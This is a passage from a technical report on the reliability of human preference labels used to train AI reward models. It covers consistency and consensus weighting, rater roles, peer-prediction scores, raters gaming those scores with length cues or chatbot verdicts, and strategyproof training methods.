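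This ratio can penalize careful judgment. Suppose one rater gives every prompt about self-harm a 90 and every prompt about privacy a 10, so her ratio is 0. Another rater gives 90 to the dangerous prompts on each theme and 10 to the safe ones. Her ratio is about 1, even if she would give the same scores a week later. Li and colleagues deliberately included prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, so an attentive rater would have reason to vary her scores within a theme.

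The link between inconsistency and permissive ratings may also have another explanation. People who treat whole topics as dangerous give high harm scores and look consistent by this ratio, while people who object only to particular requests give lower scores on average and look inconsistent. Filtering by the ratio could then remove raters with a more permissive view of harm rather than raters who answer at random.

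The effect on majority verdicts may also be smaller than the reported 18.6%. In simulations that drew five raters at a time, 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%) changed when all five came from the more consistent half, which corresponds to removing inconsistent raters. When all five came from the less consistent half, 11 changed. The reported figure may combine the two, which total 28 verdicts, or 18.7%. Removing a random half of the raters would probably flip some verdicts too, especially in this dataset, where Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to be near the middle of the range. Removing the less consistent half would raise the average score by about 6.6 points, half the difference between the two groups.

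### What repeated pairs cannot detect

Even true repeats don't detect a rater who has a stable but unintended idea of what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, and testing whether people from different groups respond differently to particular items. They also suggest rewording some questions without changing their meaning, to find judgments that depend on the wording. These checks take more work than repeating pairs. Interviews and group comparisons belong to the most thorough of their three levels of checking, which they estimate would add at least 50% to labeling costs.

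Repeats also miss a rater who always picks the longer response. Her labels may even be more stable than a careful rater's.

### When dissent is an error

Whether dissent counts as an error also depends on why the developer hired raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to decide. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may have some authority to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the public.

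| Role of raters | Is a careful rater wrong to disagree with the majority? |
|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | Only if the developer would side with the majority |
| Evidence about facts | Only if the majority has the facts right |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | No, because the developer needs to know how many people disagree |
| Authority to decide | No, although the majority may outvote her |

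If raters extend the developer's judgment, the developer can overrule them freely. Coyne gives InstructGPT as an example, because OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They recruited raters using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' labels. This is a sensible way to find people who will choose as the researchers would, and it doesn't rely on consensus among raters.

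Such a screen works best on pairs with a clear answer. When careful people split 80 to 20 on a pair, two of them agree only 68% of the time, so a careful rater would usually fall short of 75% on such pairs. A strict screen on close pairs would select people partly by luck and partly by whether they share the researchers' tastes.

On factual questions, agreement among raters is useful evidence if they are mostly right and make independent errors. On these questions, the developer should give more weight to raters with relevant knowledge, even when they are outnumbered. A doctor who disagrees with nine laypeople about a drug interaction may be the only one who is right. Coyne adds that some harms may be visible only to the people they affect, so a varied group of raters can notice more harms.

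If a developer wants to learn a community's preferences and 20% of careful raters prefer the blunter response, that 20% is part of the information the developer wants. Coyne therefore advises against judging raters in such cases by how well they agree with one another or with the developer, and recommends keeping the percentages instead of recording only the majority's choice. Consensus weighting instead shifts the percentages toward the majority, whose share rose from 74% to 91% in the RE-PO example.

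Coyne argues that even careful raters would have authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer would probably also have to agree to accept their decisions. Such a group would be like a small legislature. It could settle a question by majority vote, but giving less weight to members who often lose votes would undermine the reason for consulting a representative group.

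Mixing these roles can also defeat a project's purpose. A developer who wants to learn a community's standards but dismisses raters who disagree with its staff will mainly learn the staff's standards. Vague instructions are another problem, because raters who answer different questions will disagree even if they are careful and share the same preferences. This may be one reason agreement in preference data is often low. For example, InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that they could have applied company policy, community standards or their own values.

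Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions and choosing the role for raters that suits each one. A developer could, for example, ask about factual accuracy and tone separately. Consensus weights would be easier to defend for accuracy than for tone, because questions of accuracy have correct answers.

### Modeling several groups of raters

One way to handle minority preferences is to sort raters into types, as Miller and colleagues suggested, instead of assuming that they all share the same preferences. In the RE-PO example, a second model fitted to the minority's labels would agree with the careful minority rater 90% of the time, and her reliability would rise from 0.375 to 1.

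A single score per response cannot represent groups with different preferences. If 70% of people always prefer response A and 30% always prefer B, A wins 70% of the labels. It also wins 70% if each person picks A seven times out of ten. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same score gap in both cases, so the scores don't show whether people disagree with each other or are individually undecided. Asking each person to label the same pair twice would distinguish the two cases, because people in the first would always repeat their answer, while those in the second would do so only 58% of the time ($0.7^2+0.3^2$).

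Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, makes a related criticism by treating reward learning as a way of combining many people's preferences, like a voting rule. Researchers judge voting rules by axioms, basic conditions that any reasonable rule should meet. Micha shows that the Bradley–Terry model and broad generalizations of it fail some of these axioms, and develops new rules with stronger guarantees.

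There is some evidence that people's disagreements are stable enough to model. Li and colleagues predicted people's harm scores significantly better when they adapted safety models to individual raters, which would not be possible if the scores were purely random. People who had experienced more toxicity online tended to give higher harm scores, while men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower ones.

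However, demographic and psychological traits accounted for only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed for combinations of traits. They note that the study's design limits these figures, because most of the variation is between prompts. Still, a developer who groups raters only by age, education or politics will miss most of the differences between them. Grouping raters by their labels would probably work better, but this takes many labels per rater.

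Some methods model groups or individuals directly. Coyne describes jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022. It models every rater in the dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups should decide an answer, and in what proportions. A 2024 method by Ramesh and colleagues gives more weight during training to groups whose preferences the model currently fits badly.

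Both approaches still require checks for carelessness. Raters who always pick the longer response choose very predictably, so a model could wrongly classify them as a group that strongly prefers length. The developer must also decide how much influence each group should have, or which group's preferences to apply to a particular user. This decision can't be made from the labels alone, because it depends on the role the developer wants raters to play.

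### Weighting by care instead of opinion

A developer who needs a single reward model can still avoid penalizing unusual opinions by basing each rater's weight on an estimate of her care. If she matches herself on a share $A$ of repeated pairs, the formula from Liu and colleagues gives

$$\eta=\frac{2A-1}{1-\delta}.$$

With $\delta=0.1$, a match rate of 0.95 implies full care, 0.86 implies 80% care and 0.50 implies none. On close pairs, the best weight is proportional to $\eta$ (see the last section). Weighting this way would give the careful minority rater full weight and the coin-flipper none, whereas RE-PO gives them reliabilities of 0.375 and 0.5. The majority's response would keep its 74% share of the weight on pairs where the two groups disagree.

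Ghafouri and colleagues similarly propose multiplying each rater's contribution to the training loss by a reliability score. The score combines how consistently she answers when items are repeated, reworded or shown with the responses in reverse order, and whether her answers to related questions fit together. They say it is still unknown whether such weights produce better reward models.

These weights could still favor some opinions over others. Even if all raters read carefully, those who strongly prefer short answers will give the same label to a repeated pair more often than those who find both lengths acceptable, so their labels would count for more. Repeating only pairs that a rater found easy would reduce this effect. If raters are meant to represent the public, even a weight that measures care perfectly is open to objection, since elections do not give extra votes to people who study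 the candidates.

The number of repeats needed is also a practical obstacle. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 per rater. With 20 repeats, a rater who takes 80% care has an expected match rate of 0.86. The standard error is 0.08, which is almost as large as the gap between her and a fully careful rater. Twenty repeats are therefore enough to catch people who answer at random, but too few to set precise weights. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each, and repeating 5% of the items adds \$250 to a \$5,000 budget and gives 100 repeats per rater, close to the 110 calculated above. The average MultiPref rater gave only about 184 labels, so repeating 5% of them would give about nine repeats, and 110 repeats would add 60% to her work.

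## How raters can game consistency scores

Raters may game a score to earn money or get more work, or to make the model share their tastes or politics. Those who want only money or work have no reason to game a training weight unless it affects their pay or their access to work, as the 75% cutoff for InstructGPT's raters did. Those who want to influence the model have a reason to game the weight even if it affects neither, because it determines how far their labels move the model.

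### A shared cue can pay as well as reading

Suppose the longer response is better in 80% of pairs, and the developer shows responses in random order. A rater who always picks the longer response, without reading either, agrees on 74% of pairs with a peer who is right 90% of the time. An honest rater who is right 80% of the time does no better, just as in the earlier example of a rater who always picks the first response. Subtracting chance agreement separated the two raters in that example, but it doesn't here, because either rater's answer on one pair matches the peer's answer on a different pair 50% of the time. Both score 0.24. An honest rater who is right only 70% of the time scores 0.16, so she would earn more by always picking the longer response.

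A rater who follows the length rule also labels every repeated pair the same way both times. An honest rater who is right 80% of the time repeats her label on only 68% of pairs if her errors on the two readings are independent.

The cue pays better as more raters use it. The table shows a rater's average score after subtracting chance agreement.

| Rater | Peer reads and is right 90% of the time | Peer goes by length |
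|---|---|---|
| Reads and is right 90% of the time | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Goes by length | 0.24 | 0.50 |

Reading the responses gives a rater the highest score if everyone else reads them. Once about 24% of the other raters judge by length instead, even a rater who is right 90% of the time when she reads would score higher by doing the same, and she would save the effort of reading.

Linked comparisons don't solve the problem, because labels based on length always fit a single ranking. Under Chen and colleagues' payment for three linked comparisons, raters who all go by length would average 0.67, compared with 0.47 for the honest raters in the earlier example.

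Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove a general version of this result in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Their result covers scores that use only raters' reports, work for any group of three or more and require no knowledge of how signals are distributed. Such scores cannot distinguish careful judgments from an easily observed cue that raters also share, such as an essay's length or its number of grammatical errors. For any such score, there are therefore situations in which every rater would be better off reporting the cue. The theorem does not imply that this is true of every labeling job.

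Raters who can talk to one another can agree on a cue that isn't obvious, such as picking whichever response starts with the earlier letter of the alphabet. This earns 0.50 against another member of the group but nothing against an honest peer, so it beats honest reading only if the group makes up at least 39% of the peers. A developer can make that unlikely by drawing peers at random from a large pool. Using length as the cue is the more realistic danger, because raters can do it without any agreement and it still earns 0.24 against honest peers.

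Another defense is to judge each rater against a consensus that excludes her own labels. If three raters all flip coins, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time because her own vote helps decide it, but she agrees with each of the others only 50% of the time. Excluding her labels removes this advantage, but it doesn't stop raters from using a shared cue. The length rule reached 74% agreement even though it was compared with another person's labels.

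### Raters who ask the same chatbot

Raters can also use a chatbot's verdict as a shared cue, which can work better than using length. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) found that, on preference data, GPT-4's labels revealed more about a human rater's labels than two experts' labels revealed about each other. A rater who copied GPT-4 could therefore outscore an expert.

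Chatbot use is common on some labor platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. The share they suspected of using a chatbot ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, although every participant had an approval rate above 98%. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of Prolific participants said they used language models for open-ended questions.

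These figures are for written answers. Xu and Malkin found copying and pasting to be one of the more reliable signs of chatbot use, but that sign is absent when a rater reads a chatbot's verdict on her phone and clicks "A".

Zhang, Pang and colleagues propose that the developer also ask a chatbot to label the pairs. The developer then groups the pairs by the chatbot's label and, within each group, subtracts chance agreement from the raters' actual agreement. Two raters who both copy the chatbot give every pair in a group the same label, so their actual and chance agreement are both 100% and they score zero. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, two honest raters who are each right 90% of the time score 0.20.

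The same method works for length. If the developer compares raters only on pairs where the longer response is in the same position, raters gain nothing by following the length rule. But the developer has to know which cue raters are using.

To test the method on MultiPref's preference labels, Zhang, Pang and colleagues replaced some of the raters with simulated cheaters. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common label. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen real rater scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater. A score no better than chance would give 0.50.

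| Score | Average | 10th percentile of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with peers | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Agreement with peers against the chatbot | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Correlated agreement within chatbot groups | 0.85 | 0.77 |

In at least a tenth of the trials, each of the other four scores tended to rank cheaters above real raters. But when there were no chatbot users, Dawid and Skene's method often did better than the new score. Chatbot labels for half of the pairs were usually enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

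In this test, the developer and the cheaters used the same model. When they used different models, the cheaters' labels often still revealed a lot about human labels. The proof that honest raters earn the most also covers only raters who read some pairs and copy or guess on the rest. It requires that, after accounting for the developer's chatbot labels, people agree with one another more strongly than chatbots do. Zhang, Pang and colleagues construct a case in which raters earn more by reading each pair and blending their own judgment with the chatbot's.

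The method also works less well as chatbots improve. If the chatbot in the example were right 95% of the time, honest raters would score 0.06 instead of 0.20, because their ratings would add little information beyond the chatbot's. The models in the test, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are far weaker than the ones raters can use today.

A developer could also ask raters to explain their choices, but a chatbot can write the explanations too. Xu and Malkin cite research in which people did only slightly better than chance at recognizing machine-written text. They recommend recording keystrokes, so asking for explanations might help mainly by producing keystrokes to record. Nobody appears to have tested whether it makes raters label preferences more carefully.

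### How people behaved when peers set their pay

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) tested whether people drift toward uninformative reports when a peer-prediction score sets their pay. Each player secretly received a candy from one of two kinds of house. One kind gave M&M's 20% of the time and the other 70%, and both otherwise gave gummy bears. The player then reported which candy she had. The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw a summary of one another's reports after each round.

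Under one payment rule, two players got \$1.50 each if both claimed M&M's and \$1.20 each if both claimed gummy bears. If their claims differed, they got \$0.10 or \$0.30. Honest groups would have averaged \$0.91. The other rules were designed to make coordination harder or less attractive. A comparison group played alone for a flat \$0.90 per round.

| Payment rule | Players honest throughout | Games in which all were honest by the end | Main uninformative pattern by the end |
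|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on M&M's pays most | About 15% | At most 5% | All claim M&M's (46% of games) |
| Agreement on either candy pays the same | Not stated | Under 4% | All claim gummy bears (36%) |
| Someone gains by breaking unanimity | 20% | None | Random claims (11%) |
| Unanimity pays very little | 16% | None | All claim M&M's (under 2%) |
| Flat fee | About 67% | Does not apply | Does not apply |

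Under the first rule, the share of games in which everyone claimed M&M's rose from 8% to 46%. This could spread because a player with a gummy bear earns the most by claiming M&M's once about 21% of the others always do, and a third of the players did so from the beginning. The third and fourth rules prevented most of this coordination but didn't make people honest.

The experiment made coordination unusually easy. Players stayed in the same group and watched one another's claims, and the instructions presented false claims as acceptable. Raters of chatbot responses usually see nobody else's labels, and the developer can compare them with different peers on each pair of responses. A score that subtracts chance agreement would also give no credit to raters who always give the same answer.

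The flat fee worked in this game, but it may not work for preference labels. The players already knew which candy they had, so honesty was probably their easiest choice, whereas the easiest choice for a rater comparing two long responses is to click without reading. Gao, Mao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may be more useful when honesty takes much more effort than misreporting.

Other experiments have had better results. Gao, Mao and colleagues describe a 2012 survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the Bayesian Truth Serum was used. Lehmann reviews a study by Karger and colleagues in which some forecasters were scored against another group's median forecast. They took as much time and consulted as many sources as forecasters scored on actual outcomes, and were not significantly less accurate. Lehmann notes that the incentive to be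 truthful would have been weaker if the other group had been only as skilled as the forecasters it was used to score. This suggests that a developer should use experts as the peers for at least some pairs.

### Spot checks with and without peer scores

Suppose an expert labels a random share of the pairs, and raters earn a score on those pairs for agreeing with the expert. On all other pairs, the developer could pay a flat fee or use a peer-prediction score. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that the peer-prediction score can require more expert checks than the flat fee.

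In the length example, suppose the expert and the careful raters are each right 90% of the time, each point of score is worth \$25, and reading a pair carefully takes 50 cents' worth of effort. On a checked pair, a rater who reads carefully earns 0.32 points on average and one who follows the length rule earns 0.24, a difference of \$2. If raters get a flat fee for the other pairs, careful reading is worth the effort when the expert checks at least 25% of pairs.

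When an expert checks some pairs and a peer score is used for the rest, raters who all judge by length earn 0.50 points on each unchecked pair, compared with 0.32 for honest raters. The expert would have to check 77% of pairs before a group of honest raters earned more than a group that judges by length.

The proof covers Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, correlated agreement, the robust truth serum and several others. For each, the flat fee needs no more checks than the peer score does. It also provides a stronger guarantee, because honesty is each rater's best choice whatever the others do. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system of this kind worked well for peer grading in a large class over three years.

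However, the comparison assumes that the developer wants honesty to pay more than any other equilibrium. In the example, honesty is an equilibrium under the peer score even without checks, since a rater who switches to judging by length on her own loses \$2 and saves only 50 cents. A peer score may be enough if raters start out honest and cannot easily change their behavior together. The proof also ignores the total cost of the payments, which is more reasonable for grades and badges than for wages.

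Spot checks work only if the expert's label is closer to a careful rater's judgment than to the cue. If the expert also favors longer responses, raters will learn from the checks to do the same. On questions of taste, they may learn to imitate the expert.

A developer could get more from each check by choosing which pairs to check, though this is untested. On random pairs, the length rule (always choosing the longer response) matches a flawless expert 80% of the time, compared with 90% for the careful rater. If the shorter response is better in half of the checked pairs, the length rule matches only 50% of the time. The gap grows from 10 to 40 percentage points, so a quarter as many checks would provide the same incentive. The expert would have to label 2.5 random pairs per check to find enough pairs where the shorter response is better, but would still do over a third less work.

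### Raters who want to steer the model

A rater who cares about the model's behavior can gain by exaggerating her preferences. Suppose ten raters each compare many pairs of blunt and gentle responses. One picks the blunt response 60% of the time, and the other nine pick it 45% of the time on average. With honest labels, blunt responses win 46.5% of comparisons. If the first rater always picks the blunt response, that share rises to 50.5%, and the reward model ranks blunt responses above gentle ones.

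*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) derives a general version of this effect. If labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the trained model reflects a weighted average of the raters' reported preferences, so a rater can increase her influence by making her preferences look stronger.

A consensus weight does little to stop this rater from exaggerating. When RE-PO's model gives each response a probability close to one half, her choice has almost no effect on her estimated reliability. She can therefore exaggerate with little penalty on the pairs where a few labels can change the result.

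A rater can also lie about responses she doesn't care about. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), standard reward learning can behave like a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others. A rater who wants response A to rank above response B can help by reporting that B is worse than a third response, even if she thinks B is better.

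### The price of strategyproof training

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether a training method can remove the incentive to misreport without paying raters. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be rater $i$'s satisfaction with the trained model $\pi$. A method is strategyproof if, for every rater and whatever labels $D_{-i}$ the others give,

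$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^{\text{honest}},D_{-i}))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[J_i(\pi(D_i^{\text{false}},D_{-i}))\big].$$

They show that two existing methods for learning from raters with different preferences fail this test. In one of their examples, two raters each care about a different feature of a response, here called brevity and warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both, and response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, the method picks A because it gives them more satisfaction on average (0.5 versus 0.375). If the rater who likes brevity pretends to dislike warmth, the method picks B. Her satisfaction rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the other rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

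In the worst case, one strategic rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (2026) points out that a method that ignores all reports is strategyproof, though it is useless to the developer. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, even one that uses the reports, can leave $k$ raters with as little as $1/k$ of the average satisfaction they could have had, or a tenth for ten raters.

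The proof treats training as an election. By a classic result in voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, or almost nobody may like either of the two options.

This is a worst-case result, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid it by making further assumptions. Their method estimates how much each rater cares about each feature, takes the median across raters, and trains a model that does well even if these estimates are somewhat wrong. Suppose three raters give warmth weights of 0, 0.6 and 1. If the first rater instead claims −1, the average falls from 0.53 to 0.20, but the median stays at 0.6.

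The most a rater can gain by misreporting provably shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of labels she gives. Four times as many labels would halve this limit. The proof applies when each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and the model can vary each feature freely. But real features may conflict, as when a warmer response has to be longer.

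When preferences are lopsided, the median can also leave a large minority with no influence. If 60% of raters give warmth a weight of 0 and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median is 0, whereas the average is 0.4.

The method also needs far more labels than most datasets contain. Part of the limit on lost satisfaction grows with $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters, $d$ the number of features and $n$ the number of labels from each rater. Keeping this part constant when the number of raters doubles requires four times as many labels from each. With MultiPref's 227 raters, about 184 labels each and only 20 features, the expression is about 75, far too large for the guarantee to be useful. Kleine Buening and colleagues provide proofs but no experiments. Some evidence from a simpler setting suggests that people respond to such rules. *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear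 Regression* cites a 2015 study in which people misreported more under ordinary least squares than under a strategyproof method.

### Weights updated by accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, keep a weight for each rater and update it as evidence about her accuracy arrives. In each round, raters report a probability that one response is better. The developer trains the model on their weighted average, releases it, and learns from customers' experience which response was actually better. Each rater's weight then changes according to

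$$w_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{old}}\,(1-\alpha\,\overline{e^2}),$$

where $\overline{e^2}$ is the average squared difference between her reports and the outcomes (1 or 0), and $\alpha$ controls how quickly weights change. All weights fall, but those of accurate raters fall more slowly.

Honesty maximizes a rater's expected weight because squared error works like the quadratic scoring rule in the robust truth serum.

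Other sensible-looking rules can reward misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, a 2026 extension by Hao and Duan, gives the example of a rule that assigns a weight of 1 to reports within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to those within 0.5, and 0 to the rest. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports truthfully, but 0.6 if she reports 0.8.

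With five raters and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at 0.12. A rater who correctly gives the better response a 90% probability has an average squared error of 0.09, and her weight falls to about 0.34. Someone who always reports 50% has an average squared error of 0.25 and ends with a weight of 0.05, so the accurate rater has about seven times as much influence.

Hao and Duan also prove that the weighted forecast's average squared error approaches the best rater's as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee is weak over realistic periods. With five raters and 100 rounds, it allows an average gap of 0.27, which is larger than the average squared error of someone who always reports 50%. At one round a week, 100 rounds take almost two years. In their 2024 simulation with randomly generated preferences and outcomes, however, the weights ranked five raters in order of accuracy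 within 100 rounds.

The scheme rewards raters for predicting what customers will prefer. A rater who prefers a blunt response but expects customers to choose a gentle one gets a higher weight by picking the gentle one. Such answers are useful if the developer wants to serve those customers, but they don't reveal the rater's own preference.

The proof of honesty also assumes that raters want as much total weight as possible over all rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that raters who want to steer a model care about how the model turns out. Such a rater could report honestly for 99 rounds to build up her weight, then lie in the last round, when she no longer needs to preserve it.

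Whether a rule prevents gaming can therefore depend on what raters want. Taking the median limits raters who want to pull the result toward their own view. But Hao and Duan (2024) show that if raters want the developer to select their report, they will all converge on a common answer in the hope of being the median.

### When no outcome arrives

Each of these schemes replaces the missing correct answer with some other information, and developers often don't have it.

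| Scheme | Information needed | What the proofs show | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing raters within chatbot groups | Labels from peers and a chatbot | Reading every pair beats copying or guessing on some, if people agree strongly enough | Real labels, simulated cheaters |
| Spot checks with a flat fee | Expert labels on a random share of pairs | Honesty is best whatever others do, given enough checks | Peer grading in a large class |
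| Median of raters' preferences | Many labels from each rater | Raters gain little by misreporting, if features vary freely | None |
| Weights updated by accuracy | A later outcome for every pair | Honest forecasts earn the highest expected weight | Simulations and fine-tuning experiments |

Hao and Duan (2026) apply their scheme to questions whose answers can later be checked against traffic sensors, such as whether a road is congested. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. For most chatbot responses, the nearest substitute is users' reactions. If users tend to approve of flattery, the scheme will give more weight to raters who predict that flattery will win.

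If a developer used the learned consensus as the outcome instead, raters would earn weight by predicting the majority, which the scheme was meant to prevent. Hao and Duan prove that honesty is not each rater's best choice when weights are estimated with the EM algorithm, including in common versions of Dawid and Skene's method, because raters can appear more reliable by siding with the majority.

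Developers who collect labels from their own users have even fewer options. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are impractical when users are anonymous. It proposes filtering and weighting their labels based on the difference in performance between the models that write the responses. The developer needs to know only which model is better overall, not which response is better in each pair. But if the better model also writes longer responses, a user who always picks the longer one will look reliable, while a careful user who prefers the weaker model's style may not.
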